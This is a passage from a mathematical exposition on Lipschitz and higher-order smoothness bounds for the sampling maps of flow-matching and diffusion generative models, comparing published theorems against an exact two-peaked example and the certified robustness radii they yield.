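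Let p be α-strongly log-concave, so that −log p has curvature at least α in every direction. The Gaussian factor in the posterior density adds curvature t²/(1−t)² = u². The Brascamp–Lieb inequality states that a density whose negative logarithm has curvature at least γ has variance at most 1/γ in every direction. So c = 1/(α + u²), and the integral is

[½ log(α + u²) − log(1+u)] from 0 to ∞ = −½ log α.

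T is therefore 1/√α-Lipschitz. A Gaussian target with standard deviation 1/√α attains this bound, so no α-strongly log-concave target gives a more sensitive map than that Gaussian does. With α = 4 and an output tolerance of 0.1, the certified radius is 0.2.

In 2000, Caffarelli proved the same Lipschitz constant, 1/√α, for the optimal transport map from standard Gaussian noise to an α-strongly log-concave target. *Heat flow, log-concavity, and Lipschitz transport maps* (Brigati and Pedrotti, 2024) recounts this result and the one that followed it in 2012, when Kim and Milman replaced the optimal map with the heat-flow map. To construct this map, they let the data diffuse towards Gaussian noise, take the deterministic flow that has the same distribution at every time, and reverse it. The reversed flow is the probability-flow equation of a diffusion model, so their theorem already concerned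 a sampling map.

Every bound on the heat-flow map is also a bound on the sampling map of exact flow matching. Dividing the straight-line path xₜ by √(t² + (1−t)²) gives the diffusion path, run at a different speed. Because this factor depends only on time, the rescaling turns solutions of one flow into solutions of the other. The factor is 1 at both ends, so the two flows have the same sampling map T. The one-sided bound is also the same, because the rescaling adds the derivative of log(factor) to λ, and that derivative integrates to zero.

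The optimal transport map is another matter. It agrees with T on the line and for Gaussian data, but in general the two differ.

A lower bound on the posterior covariance controls the inverse map. If the curvature of −log p is at most B, the Cramér–Rao inequality gives a posterior variance of at least 1/(B + u²), and the same integration shows that J shrinks no direction by more than a factor of √B. This holds even when p has several peaks. In the two-peaked example, the curvature never exceeds 4 because the valley between the peaks only lowers it, so T⁻¹ is 2-Lipschitz. T⁻¹ attains that rate far out in the tails. For this target, recovering the noise from a sample is therefore much more stable than producing the sample.

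### Allowing valleys

A target with more than one peak is not log-concave. The usual remedy is to write

p = e^−(V+H),

where V has curvature at least α and H is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its slope never exceeds L. The function H may dig valleys into the density, but only of limited steepness. Probabilists call such a p a log-Lipschitz perturbation of a strongly log-concave density.

Several groups bounded heat-flow maps beyond the log-concave case. Neeman (2022) treated certain perturbations of the Gaussian, and Mikulincer and Shenfeld treated targets that combine boundedness with a weaker form of log-concavity, as well as Gaussian mixtures. For mixtures of Gaussians with common covariance s²I and centres within distance ρ of their mean, we can get a bound directly from the formula of the previous section, ∇v = a(t)I + [t(1−t)/σₜ⁴]·C. The covariance C of the centres is at most ρ²I, and the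 two time integrals are already known, so

Lip(T) ≤ s·exp(ρ²/(2s²)).

For two equal peaks this is exact.

Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld (2024) handled general log-Lipschitz perturbations. Their theorem gives a map from e^−V to e^−(V+H), assuming the third derivatives of V are bounded by K₃. Brigati and Pedrotti quote the map's Lipschitz constant as exp(5L²/α + 5√π·L/√α + LK₃/(2α²)). Composing this map with Caffarelli's gives a map from Gaussian noise to p, whose Lipschitz constant has an extra factor of 1/√α.

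Brigati and Pedrotti go from the noise to p in one step and need no third derivatives. Their proof compares the posterior with the one that we would have if H were absent. Write γ = α + u². Without H the variance is at most 1/γ. Restoring H shifts the probability mass by at most L/γ, in the sense that one can match the two distributions point by point with no pair further apart than that. Standard deviations obey a triangle inequality, so the standard deviation in any direction is at most L/γ + 1/√γ, and

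c = (L/γ + 1/√γ)² = L²/γ² + 2L/γ^(3/2) + 1/γ.

Brigati and Pedrotti integrate along the diffusion path, but the straight-line formula is just as easy. The three terms, each multiplied by u, contribute L²/(2α), 2L/√α and, together with the −1/(1+u), −½ log α. The result is their theorem:

Lip(T) ≤ (1/√α)·exp(L²/(2α) + 2L/√α).

### How loose the bounds are

The two-peaked example allows a test. Its density is proportional to exp(−2x²)·cosh(4x), so we can take V = 2x² and H = −log cosh(4x), up to a constant. Then α = 4 and L = 4, and the theorem gives

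½·exp(2 + 4) ≈ 202.

The true Lipschitz constant is 3.69, which is ½·e². The first part of the exponent is therefore exactly right, and the bound is too large by a factor of exp(2L/√α) = e⁴ ≈ 55. For peaks half as wide, the bound is about 2.2 million and the true constant is 745.

This factor comes from one step of the proof. At x = 0, the posterior in the example is a mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1/γ and centres at ±L/γ, so its variance is L²/γ² + 1/γ. The proof uses the triangle inequality, which adds the standard deviations L/γ and 1/√γ, although in this example the variances add. The resulting bound on the variance is therefore too large by the cross term 2L/γ^(3/2), which integrates to 2L/√α.

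The cross term cannot simply be dropped, because the theorem has to hold for every density with the same α and L. On the line, take the density proportional to exp(−αx²/2 + L|x|), which has a sharp notch at zero. The derivative of its sampling map there is

(2/√α)·Φ(L/√α)·exp(L²/(2α)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the noise. For α = L = 4 this is 7.2. The smallest constant valid for the whole class therefore lies somewhere between 7.2 and 202. The example also shows that the quadratic term in the exponent is necessary. It goes back to Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld, though Gwóźdź (2026), in *Caffarelli Estimates under Lipschitz Perturbations*, points out that their formula has the wrong sign in front of L|x|. Brigati and Pedrotti repeat that sign.

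The bound depends heavily on how we split p into V and H. Brigati and Pedrotti give a general recipe for a density whose negative logarithm is strongly convex outside some ball. It sets H equal to a negative quadratic inside the ball and continues it with constant slope outside. Applied to the two-peaked density with the best ball we can find, the recipe gives a bound of about 3 × 10²². To get the bound of 202, we had to know the formula for p and see the good split.

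Conforti and Eichinger (2025), in *A coupling approach to Lipschitz transport maps*, use a different method to handle log-Lipschitz perturbations. They express the potential whose gradient drives the flow as the value function of a control problem. They start two copies of the controlled random process close together and drive the second with the mirror image of the first one's noise, so that the copies tend to meet. The sooner they meet, the less the value function can vary with the starting point, and this bounds the second derivatives that enter the Lipschitz constant. The method needs V to be convex only at long range, and it can use a bound on second derivatives instead of one on third derivatives. However, the resulting constant contains a double exponential in L²/α, and for the two-peaked example it exceeds e⁹⁰⁰⁰. They call the note a proof of concept and attribute the size of the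 constant to one crude estimate they chose not to refine.

They also quote the constant of Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld differently from Brigati and Pedrotti, putting a factor of 10 in front of every term. In the example, the two versions give about 10¹⁶ and 6 × 10²⁵, both too large to be useful as certificates.

The optimal transport map resisted this kind of estimate for longer. Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld conjectured that it, too, has a Lipschitz constant that depends only on L when the target is a log-Lipschitz perturbation of the standard Gaussian, and Gwóźdź proved this in September 2026. Her constant is

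𝒞(L) = (2L + √(4L²+2))/√2 · exp(2L² + L√(4L²+2)),

which grows like L·exp(4L²). The necessary growth is exp(L²/2), so the leading coefficient in the exponent is eight times larger than the known obstruction requires. For V with curvature at least α, the bound becomes 𝒞(L/√α)/√α.

On the line, all these maps preserve order and therefore equal T, which makes the constants comparable.

| Result | Lipschitz constant | Two-peaked example |
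|---|---|---|
| Exact value | s·exp(m²/(2s²)) | 3.69 |
| Brigati and Pedrotti | (1/√α)·exp(L²/(2α) + 2L/√α) | 202 |
| Gwóźdź | 𝒞(L/√α)/√α | 4.2 × 10⁷ |
| Fathi, Mikulincer and Shenfeld, then Caffarelli | (1/√α)·exp(5L²/α + 5√π·L/√α + LK₃/(2α²)) | 1.2 × 10¹⁶ |
| Conforti and Eichinger | double exponential in L²/α | above e⁹⁰⁰⁰ |

With a tolerance of 0.1, the best of these general theorems certifies a radius of 0.0005, while the exact constant certifies 0.027.

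Gwóźdź has a second result that is much tighter for large changes. When the target is an L-log-Lipschitz perturbation of the standard Gaussian, the optimal transport map moves no point by more than L. Two outputs can therefore be at most 2L further apart than their inputs. After rescaling to the two-peaked example this reads

|T(x) − T(y)| ≤ ½|x − y| + 2.

For starting points more than about 0.63 apart, this bound is tighter than the one given by the exact Lipschitz constant, 3.69. It does not help with tiny changes, because the 2 does not shrink with |x − y|. In higher dimensions it applies to the optimal transport map, not the sampling map of a flow.

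### What "dimension-free" leaves out

None of the constants in the table explicitly contains the number of coordinates d, so the literature calls them dimension-free. But α and L are properties of the data, and L usually grows with d.

For two Gaussian peaks in d dimensions with s = 0.5 and centres at (1,…,1) and (−1,…,−1), each centre lies at distance √d from the origin, so the exact Lipschitz constant of T is ½·exp(2d). This is about 240 million when d = 10. The map really does steepen as d grows, because the peaks are further apart and less probability lies between them.

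If each of the d coordinates independently follows the one-dimensional two-peaked distribution, the sampling map acts on each coordinate separately, so its Lipschitz constant is 3.69 for every d. But the gradient of H has d components of size up to 4, so L = 4√d, and Brigati and Pedrotti's bound becomes ½·exp(2d + 4√d), which is about 8 × 10¹³ for ten coordinates.

The covariance formula itself introduces no loss in this case. For independent coordinates the posterior covariance is diagonal, each diagonal entry equals the posterior variance in the one-dimensional problem, and integrating the largest entry gives 3.69. The loss comes from replacing the covariance with its worst value over all densities with slope L. Images and other data with many partly independent features look more like the second case than the first in that respect, and a global slope constant is probably a poor summary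 of them.

### Rougher densities

A log-Lipschitz perturbation may have corners but no steeper irregularities. In April 2026 Stéphanovitch extended the theory to what he calls weakly log-concave densities. They have the form

p = e^(−u+a),

where u is convex with curvature at least α (here u is a function, not the signal-to-noise ratio), and a satisfies |a(x) − a(y)| ≤ K‖x − y‖^β for some β between 0 and 1. With β = 1, a is K-Lipschitz and we are back in the earlier setting. With β = ½, it may have cusps as sharp as that of √|x|. The function u may be infinite outside a convex set, so the definition also admits data confined to a box or a ball, such as pixel values with fixed limits. It does not admit data on separate islands, and the tails must be at least as thin as those of a Gaussian.

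Brigati and Pedrotti show that thin tails alone do not bound the posterior variance. They construct distributions on the real line, with arbitrarily thin tails, for which this variance is unbounded at every noise level.

Under weak log-concavity, Stéphanovitch proves that

∫₀¹ λ(t) dt ≤ C,

where C depends on α, β, K and the schedule but not on d. It follows that T is e^C-Lipschitz. The theorem applies to the straight-line path, to the diffusion path, and to stochastic interpolants, a variant of flow matching that injects extra noise in the middle of the path and removes it again before the end.

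The reason why the integral converges is easiest to see near t = 1. There the posterior has a width of about 1−t. Over such a short distance a changes by at most about K(1−t)^β, so the posterior is nearly as concentrated as it would be without a, and the excess expansion is of order

K(1−t)^β/(1−t) = K(1−t)^(β−1).

The integral of this estimate up to t = 1 is finite for every positive β. With β = 0, where a may jump, the estimate would become K/(1−t), whose integral diverges. Earlier in the flow, the posterior is wide and a can vary greatly across it. Stéphanovitch accounts for this with a factor of the form exp(C′K²/(α + t²/(1−t)²)^β), which is largest at t = 0, where it equals exp(C′K²/α^β).

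This factor multiplies the bound on λ(t), so exponentiating the integral of λ to bound T gives an exponential within an exponential, as in Conforti and Eichinger's theorem. Stéphanovitch acknowledges that his constants are exponential in the parameters. He adds that they do not grow with the region that the data occupy, which for a standard Gaussian already has a radius of about √d, whereas several earlier analyses have the size of the support in the exponent. The two-peaked example satisfies his assumptions with α = K = 4 and β = 1, so the theorem guarantees that its sampling map has a finite Lipschitz constant, but we cannot compute one from it because he gives no value for C or C′.

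The theorem shows which kinds of target have a Lipschitz sampling map, and it covers a much wider class than earlier theorems, but one cannot derive a certified radius from it. To analyse trained models with it, Stéphanovitch also has to assume that the learned field is as regular as the exact one.

### The ordinary constant near the end of the flow

Stéphanovitch also bounds the ordinary Lipschitz constant of the field under the same assumptions:

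‖∇v(x,t)‖ ≤ C/(1−t),

again with C independent of d. As with data at a single point, this certifies nothing about T by itself. If we stop the flow at t = 1−ε, the Grönwall bound is

exp(∫₀^(1−ε) C/(1−t) dt) = ε^(−C),

which has no finite limit as ε goes to zero.

Stéphanovitch reports two earlier, weaker bounds. Gao and colleagues (2024) proved one of order (1−t)⁻³ for the straight-line path, under stronger assumptions on the density, and Zhou and Liu (2025) proved one of order d(1−t)⁻³ for data with bounded support. The cube can arise from the covariance formula. If the data lie in a ball of radius R, the posterior variance is at most R², so the first term of ∇v is at most tR²/(1−t)³. For d pixels with values between 0 and 1, R² = d/4, which also gives the factor d.

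This estimate does not account for the posterior narrowing as t approaches 1. If the density is regular enough, the posterior variance falls like (1−t)², which cancels two of the three powers of 1/(1−t). This greatly reduces the Grönwall factor, which is the exponential of the rate's integral. At ε = 0.01 and with constants equal to 1, the factor is 100 for the rate 1/(1−t) and about e⁵⁰⁰⁰ for the rate (1−t)⁻³.

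Stéphanovitch describes two earlier papers that bound the derivative of the exact velocity field. Benton and colleagues (2023) derived a formula for the field's Jacobian and used it to bound the ordinary Lipschitz constant for log-concave targets and for certain bounded distributions smoothed with Gaussian noise. Their bound depends on the dimension and gives no rate at each time near t = 1. Kunkel (2025) used the posterior covariance to bound the time integral of the ordinary Lipschitz constant, which is the quantity that appears in a Grönwall bound. She also shows that the noise schedule makes some singular contribution unavoidable. Her analysis depends on the dimension and requires the covariance to behave in a prescribed way as the noise vanishes, which she verifies only under strong assumptions on the target.

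The older kind of bound is still used where its size does not matter. *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (October 2026) relies on an ordinary Lipschitz constant for the exact field up to time 1−δ. This constant is proportional to the dimension and to δ^(−3κ₁), where κ₁ is a fixed exponent. The paper uses it to prove that the differential equation has exactly one solution from each starting point, which requires only that the constant be finite.

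For some targets, even the ordinary constant has a finite integral. Stéphanovitch notes that if the convex part u of a weakly log-concave density also has curvature bounded from above, which excludes hard edges, the rate for the usual diffusion schedules often improves to (1−t)^(−(2−β)/2). The integral then converges because (2−β)/2 is less than 1. He wants to keep targets with hard edges, so he does not pursue this refinement.

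The rate 1/(1−t) is enough to control the error of the numerical solver. The error of an Euler step depends on the step length times the ordinary constant, so Stéphanovitch makes each step proportional to the remaining time, which keeps this product bounded until the flow stops. With N such steps, and with the flow stopped slightly before t = 1, the Wasserstein distance between the distribution of the computed samples and the target is of order √d/N, up to logarithmic factors, plus the accumulated error of the learned field. This distance is the smallest root-mean-square distance that samples must move to turn one distribution into the other.

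## Theorems on second and higher derivatives

The theorems so far bound how much the sampling map stretches, but not how quickly the stretching changes between starting points. In the two-peaked example, the derivative of T falls from 3.69 to 1.59 as the noise moves from 0 to 0.2. The second derivative of T measures this change, and it also determines how fast the model's log-density changes with the input.

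### The equation for the second derivative

Let H(t) be the second derivative of the position x(t) with respect to the starting point x₀. It takes two directions a and b and returns a vector H[a,b], the rate at which Ja changes when the starting point moves along b. Its norm ‖H‖ is the greatest length of H[a,b] over all unit vectors a and b.

We get the equation for H by differentiating dJ/dt = ∇v(x(t),t)·J once more with respect to x₀. The product rule gives one term in which J changes and one in which ∇v changes because the path has moved:

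dH/dt = ∇v·H + ∇²v[J,J], H(0) = 0.

H starts at zero because J(0) is the identity matrix for every starting point. The field then continually adds ∇²v[J,J] to H, and the rest of the flow stretches or shrinks each addition, as in the equation for conditioning. If the field is linear in x, as it is for Gaussian data, then ∇²v = 0 and H stays at zero.

Suppose that ‖∇v‖ ≤ L and ‖∇²v‖ ≤ M at all positions and times. The two copies of J contribute at most e^{2Lt}, and a disturbance added at time t grows by at most e^{L(1−t)} before the end. Hence

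‖H(1)‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ e^{L(1−t)}·M·e^{2Lt} dt = M·e^L·(e^L − 1)/L.

The one-sided constant λ can replace L. With M = 1, the bound is 23.6 for L = 2, and it drops to 0.059 if the same field contracts with λ = −2. M has no one-sided version, because ∇²v[J,J] can push H in any direction. When the constants vary with time, we write G(t) for the exponential of the integral of λ from 0 to t, and the bound becomes

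‖H(1)‖ ≤ G(1)·∫₀¹ M(t)G(t) dt.

### Derivatives of the exact field as cumulants

For the exact field, the posterior covariance formula for ∇v extends to higher derivatives. The logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant, as a function of x, is a cumulant generating function, so each derivative brings down a factor κ = t/(1−t)² and turns one cumulant into the next. The first cumulant is the mean D, the second is the covariance, and the third is the average of the threefold product of x₁ − D with itself, which measures how lopsided the posterior is. Since v = (D − x)/(1−t),

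∇²v = t²/(1−t)⁵ · κ₃(x₁ | xₜ = x),

and for every k ≥ 2

∇ᵏv = tᵏ/(1−t)^{2k+1} · κₖ₊₁(x₁ | xₜ = x).

The Jacobian of the exact field thus varies with position only where the posterior is skewed. A symmetric posterior of any width has κ₃ = 0.

In the two-peaked example, the posterior is symmetric at x = 0 and very nearly Gaussian far from it. The skew is greatest in between, where a point probably belongs to one peak but might still belong to the other. Differentiating the formula for ∂v/∂x in the section on exact cases gives

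∂²v/∂x² = −[2m³t²(1−t)/σₜ⁶]·sech²(tmx/σₜ²)·tanh(tmx/σₜ²).

At each time, the largest absolute value of ∂²v/∂x² is M(t) = 0.77·m³t²(1−t)/σₜ⁶. For m = 1 and s = 0.5, M(t) reaches its maximum of 12.9 about three quarters of the way through the flow, and the largest value of |∂v/∂x| is 4.24. With these constants as M and L, the formula bounds |T″| by about 14,400. The time-dependent bound is much smaller, at 28.6. For m = 1, the substitution w = t/σₜ turns the integral in this bound into 0.77 times the integral of w²·exp(w²/2) from 0 to 1/s.

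The quantile formula T′(x₀) = φ(x₀)/p(T(x₀)) gives the true value. Taking logarithms and differentiating,

T″ = −T′·(x₀ + ℓ′(T)·T′), with ℓ = log p.

The largest |T″| is about 17, at noise values near ±0.05. The one-sided bound on T′ was exact for this target, but the corresponding bound on T″ is 1.7 times too large because it multiplies the largest ∇v by the largest ∇²v. No path can meet both at the same time, since the field separates points fastest at x = 0, where its second derivative vanishes.

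None of this carries over to a trained network that merely fits the exact field well. Suppose the learned field in this example differs from the exact one by the ripple 0.001·sin(100x). The ripple adds about 0.0000005 to the squared-error loss, too little to notice. But it changes ∂v/∂x by up to 0.1 and ∂²v/∂x² by up to 10, which is nearly as large as the exact field's largest second derivative. A low training loss is therefore weak evidence about second derivatives, which is one reason to penalise them directly during training.

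### How far a measured Jacobian can be trusted

If ‖H‖ ≤ M_T for every starting point, the Jacobian changes by at most M_T·r over a distance r. Putting this into the identity that adds up the stretching along a segment gives

‖T(y₀) − T(x₀)‖ ≤ ‖J(x₀)‖·r + ½M_T·r², r = ‖y₀ − x₀‖.

Setting the right-hand side equal to the tolerance η and solving for r yields a certified radius that uses the local Jacobian.

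At the noise value 0.67, which produces a sample at the centre of the right-hand peak, T′ is 0.80. If we allow the output to change by 0.5, the global Lipschitz constant of 3.69 certifies a radius of 0.5/3.69 = 0.135. For the local calculation, with M_T = 17, we solve 0.80r + 8.5r² = 0.5, which certifies a radius of 0.200. The true radius is 0.476, the distance from 0.67 to the noise value that produces the sample 0.5.

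A further certificate uses the second derivative at the same starting point and a bound on the third derivative. In this example |T‴| is largest at 0, and differentiating the formula for T″ gives T‴(0) = −609. The table compares the certificates at the centre of the right-hand peak, for this target and for one with peaks half as wide.

| Information used | s = 0.5, tolerance 0.5 | s = 0.5, tolerance 0.1 | s = 0.25, tolerance 0.1 |
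|---|---|---|---|
| Global Lipschitz constant | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.00013 |
| Local T′, global bound on T″ | 0.200 | 0.071 | 0.00025 |
| Local T′ and T″, global bound on T‴ | 0.154 | 0.073 | 0.00018 |
| True radius | 0.476 | 0.12 | 0.23 |

Using the second derivative helps most when the tolerance η is small, because the quadratic term then matters less and the radius approaches η/T′(x₀). For tolerances above about 1.3, the plain Lipschitz constant gives a larger certified radius. Using the third derivative barely increases the radius at a tolerance of 0.1 and reduces it at 0.5.

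For narrow peaks, a global bound on the second derivative hardly helps. The second derivative's largest value is about 3.3 million, again in the valley, and with a global bound we cannot rule out curvature that large right next to the starting point. The certified radius is therefore still about 900 times too small. A bound that holds only near the starting point works much better. In the wider example, |T″| stays below 5 at all noise values within 0.476 of the starting point, and using this local bound raises the certified radius from 0.200 to 0.316.

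At the valley itself, higher derivatives give a warning. Near zero, the expansion of the map is

T(x₀) ≈ 3.69x₀ − 101x₀³,

and the two terms are equal in size at x₀ = 0.19. The linear prediction there is 0.70, and the true sample is 0.49. Including the cubic term makes the prediction worse, because the two terms cancel and leave almost zero. For s = 0.25, the terms become equal at a distance of 0.0002, so a Jacobian measured at the valley describes the map only within that distance.

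### Sensitivity of the log-density

The log-density that a flow model assigns to the sample T(x₀) is log φ(x₀) − log|det J|, where φ is now the density of the noise in any number of dimensions. If the starting point moves along coordinate k, the second term changes at the rate

∂ log|det J|/∂x₀ₖ = tr(J⁻¹·H[·,eₖ]),

where eₖ is the unit vector along that coordinate. The log-density itself needs only first derivatives of T, but its sensitivity needs second derivatives and the inverse of J.

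One can compute this sensitivity without the whole array H. Marzouk, Ren and Zech (2025), in *Distribution learning via neural differential equations*, recall that the log-density along a path changes at the rate −tr(∇v), a fact known as the instantaneous change of variables formula. Let g(t) be the gradient of this log-density with respect to x₀. Differentiating the formula gives

dg/dt = −J(t)ᵀ·∇tr(∇v), g(0) = −x₀.

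For the two-peaked example, the total rate of change is −x₀ − T″/T′. It reaches 5.6 per unit of noise between the peaks, at a noise value of about 0.07, and is practically zero at the centre of a peak.

The trace is a sum of d terms, so dimension-free bounds on J and H need not give a dimension-free bound on the gradient of log|det J|. If d independent coordinates each have the two-peaked distribution, ‖J‖ is at most 3.69 and ‖H‖ at most 17 for every d, but each component of the gradient can reach 5.7. The gradient's norm can therefore reach 5.7√d, or about 310 for an image with 3,072 coordinates. A change in the noise too small to alter the image noticeably could still change its computed log-density greatly.

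Marzouk and colleagues study how errors in a learned field affect the distribution of the samples on bounded domains. They bound the Wasserstein distance to the target using the largest error in the field's values and the field's Lipschitz constant. For the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average difference between the two log-densities, they also need to control the field's first derivatives. Gradients of the log-density also depend on the field's second derivatives, which fitting the field's values does not control.

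### The recursion for higher orders

Differentiating again gives an equation for the third derivative of the position, K₃. If all three directions are the same, it reads

dK₃/dt = ∇v·K₃ + 3∇²v[J,H] + ∇³v[J,J,J].

In general, order k has one term for each way of dividing k objects into groups. A division into j groups contributes ∇ʲv applied to j derivatives of the path, whose orders are the sizes of the groups. This is Faà di Bruno's formula for the derivatives of a composition. Order 2 has 2 terms, order 3 has 5, order 4 has 15 and order 10 has 115,975.

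Only the division into a single group contains the unknown kth derivative of the map, and there it is multiplied by ∇v. The other terms contain only lower-order derivatives of the map. The equation at each order is therefore linear with a known forcing term, and we can bound the derivatives one order at a time. Stéphanovitch (2024) states this as a lemma in *Smooth transport map via diffusion process*. If the integral of the largest eigenvalue of ∇v along a path and the integrals of ‖∇²v‖, …, ‖∇ᵏv‖ together stay below A, then the kth derivative of the map at the path's starting point is at most a constant that depends only on k and A. Contraction can tighten this bound only through ∇v, because the higher derivatives of v enter through their norms.

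The constants grow quickly because the last term contains k copies of J, so a field that stretches by a factor K can produce a kth derivative of order Kᵏ. For example, for the peaks with s = 0.25, the largest first derivative is 745, the largest second derivative is about 3.3 million, and the largest third derivative is about 10¹¹.

*Universal Approximation for Log-concave Distributions using Well-conditioned Normalizing Flows* (Lee, Pabbaraju et al., 2021) uses the same recursion to show that, on any bounded region, the derivatives of a flow map are bounded up to the order to which the field is smooth. It gives no numerical constants. The aim is to replace the flow with a different kind of network, a chain of simple invertible blocks, without making the chain's Jacobian nearly singular. The proof cuts the flow into short pieces and approximates each one. A small error in the first piece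 shifts the point at which the next Jacobian is evaluated, which changes the Jacobian of the whole chain by at most the shift times the second derivative. Without a bound on the second derivative, the chain could approximate the flow's outputs closely and still have quite different sensitivities.

Lee and colleagues also prove that if a program steps the equation for J along with the path, using the same Euler-type rule, the matrix it obtains is exactly the Jacobian of the map the program computes. This Jacobian converges to that of the exact flow as the steps shrink, and the constant in the error depends on the field's second derivatives. Higher-order solvers need more smoothness, and Marzouk and colleagues cite a result of Huang and colleagues (2024) in which convergence of a solver of order p requires the first p+1 derivatives of the learned score to be bounded.

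For the inverse map, differentiating T⁻¹(T(x₀)) = x₀ twice gives the second derivative −J⁻¹H[J⁻¹·,J⁻¹·]. Its norm is at most ‖H‖/σ_min³, where σ_min is the smallest singular value of J. This bound can be far too large when the map bends in one place and contracts in another. In the two-peaked example, combining the worst values of |T″| and σ_min gives a bound of 136, but the second derivative of T⁻¹ never exceeds about 1.3. The inverse map compresses the valley, which smooths out the bend.

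### One more derivative than the density

These recursions turn bounds on the field into bounds on the map. A theorem about data distributions also requires a proof that the integrals of the field's derivatives are finite, which is hardest near the end of the flow. Near t = 1 the posterior has width about 1−t, so its third cumulant could be of order (1−t)³. The cumulant formula then allows ∇²v to grow like (1−t)⁻², whose integral diverges. The data density must be smooth enough to make the posterior less skewed than this.

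In one dimension, the formula for T″ contains the first derivative of log p, the formula for T‴ contains the second, and so on, so T has one more derivative than the density. For the notched density of the previous section, proportional to exp(−2x² + 4|x|), the slope of log p jumps at zero, and T″ jumps from 209 to −209. If log p has a cusp like that of √|x|, its slope is unbounded near the cusp, and so is T″. The first derivative of T remains bounded in that case, by the theorem on weakly log-concave densities in the previous section, so a target can have a Lipschitz certificate even if T″ has no bound.

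Stéphanovitch (2024) proves the corresponding statement in every dimension. He considers densities of the form

p(x) = exp(−‖x‖²/2 + a(x)),

where a is bounded and has β derivatives. For fractional β, this means that the last whole derivative changes over a distance r by at most a constant times r to the power of the remaining fraction, and he requires slightly more than this, by a logarithmic factor. The theorem then provides a map T from Gaussian noise to p with β+1 derivatives, all of them bounded over the whole space. The inverse map is equally smooth. Earlier theory for optimal transport maps, which began with Caffarelli in 1992, had the same gain of one derivative, but it needed bounded domains and densities bounded away from zero. Its extensions to unbounded domains gave only local results.

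His T is the heat-flow map, which he calls the Langevin map. He also proves that it equals the Föllmer map, which Dai and colleagues constructed in 2023 with a flow over finite time. That flow is the deterministic sampler on the diffusion path, and the schedule does not affect the sampling map, so the theorem also applies to the exact sampling map of flow matching.

The proof avoids the divergent estimate by moving derivatives from the Gaussian noise onto the data density. Let r be the ratio of p to the Gaussian density, and let q = 1−t² be the variance of the remaining noise on the diffusion path. The field is the gradient of the logarithm of a blurred version of r, divided by t. For the derivative of order k, Stéphanovitch lets k−1 derivatives act on r and leaves only two for the Gaussian blur. Each of these two costs a factor of q^{−1/2}, but they multiply the variation of r's derivatives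 across the posterior, which is small because the posterior is narrow. When β is a whole number, the resulting estimate is

1/(q·log(1/q)^θ),

where θ is the exponent of the extra logarithmic factor. Its integral down to q = 0 is finite exactly when θ > 1, which explains the slightly stronger smoothness requirement.

Data confined to a ball are harder, because the derivatives of r grow without limit near the boundary. Stéphanovitch treats densities on the unit ball that fade to zero at the edge at a controlled rate. The sampling map is still Lipschitz everywhere, but the bound on its higher derivatives holds only for noise of length at most log(1/ε), and it grows like a power of log(1/ε). The excluded noise vectors have total probability of order ε. In high dimension the range must be large. Noise for a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 55, so log(1/ε) must be at least 55 to cover typical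 noise, and the bound contains an unspecified power of that number.

Neither theorem yields a certified radius. The constants depend on the dimension d as well as on β, θ and the bound on a, and Stéphanovitch gives no values for them. One step of the proof sums over all d² pairs of coordinates, and the last step exponentiates the result. The two-peaked density does not satisfy the assumptions of the first theorem, because its log-density relative to the Gaussian with the same tail curvature contains the unbounded term log cosh(4x), which grows like 4|x|. We could find the first three derivatives for this density only because the quantile formula is available. Stéphanovitch lists higher-order regularity as an open problem in the 2026 paper with the dimension-free bounds on the first derivative.

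### From the map back to the field

Marzouk and colleagues instead start with a given map T and ask how smooth a field must be to produce it. Their field moves every point in a straight line at constant speed, so its value at (1−t)x + tT(x) is T(x) − x. Among all fields that produce T, this one has the least average kinetic energy, the squared speed averaged along the paths. It generally differs from the exact field of flow matching with independent pairs, which has curved paths.

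Write ‖T‖_k for the size of T together with its first k derivatives, and let c be the largest norm of the inverse of (1−t)I + t∇T over all positions and times. Their theorem states that the corresponding size of the field is at most

2·k^{k³+k}·e^{k²+k}·γ^{3k²−2k+1}, with γ = max(2, 1+c)·(1 + ‖T‖_k + max‖x‖).

This bound is polynomial in ‖T‖_k, while the Grönwall bound from the field to the map is exponential. A smooth map therefore has at least one reasonably smooth field, although a smooth field can produce a very steep map. The result matters for network size because a network needs fewer parameters to approximate a smooth field. For triangular maps, in which each output coordinate depends only on the input coordinates up to its own, a polynomial in the smoothness of the two densities also bounds the field. Both densities are defined on bounded domains and bounded away from zero.

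The explicit constants are too large to give useful numerical bounds. For the identity map on the unit ball, the field is zero, but the theorem's bound with k = 2 exceeds 8 × 10¹². The formula also cannot be used to bound the sensitivity of a trained network, because it assumes a bound on T.

### Why an average bound certifies no single input

All the bounds above hold at every position, so rare positions can make them very large. Guan, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching*, work with averages instead. Their flow moves observed outcomes, such as those of treated patients, to the outcomes expected if the whole population had been treated. They pair each starting outcome with a target outcome and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to points on the line between them. The velocity field is v(x) = E[Δ | X = x], where Δ is the displacement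 from start to target and X is the noisy position.

Short displacements keep the derivatives of this field small on average. On the line, differentiating twice as in the cumulant formula gives

∂²v/∂x² = E[(Δ − E[Δ|X])·(G − E[G|X])² | X = x]/σ²,

where σG is the added noise. Squaring, averaging over positions and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then shows that the average squared second derivative is at most a fixed number times (E|Δ|⁴)^{1/2}/σ⁴. Guan and colleagues control the average derivatives they need in d dimensions by moments of the displacement up to the fifth, without any uniform bound on the field.

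Such averages are enough to prove results about the distribution of the samples. If the fields are exact, the sampler adds fresh noise at each step, and the smoothing and the displacement moment stay fixed, then the number of steps needed for a given KL error grows almost linearly with the dimension.

Their own example shows that the field's derivative can be small on average but very large at some points. Most points in the example do not move, while a fraction p, drawn from a distribution twice as wide, travel a long way. Far enough from zero, the wide group always dominates. As p shrinks, the transition between the groups moves out to positions that almost no path visits, and the field changes more steeply there. The average of |∂v/∂x|² tends to zero while its largest value tends to infinity. They choose the travelling speed so that a deterministic Euler solver sends distant starting points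 almost to zero in its first step. The computed samples then stay within a bounded range, although the exact ones do not, and the KL error is infinite for every p.

A bound on the average limits how many inputs can have a large second derivative. If the mean of ‖∇²v‖² is A, then by Markov's inequality ‖∇²v‖ exceeds M with probability at most A/M². This doesn't identify those inputs, and a certificate for one input has to cover every path that starts within the certified radius.

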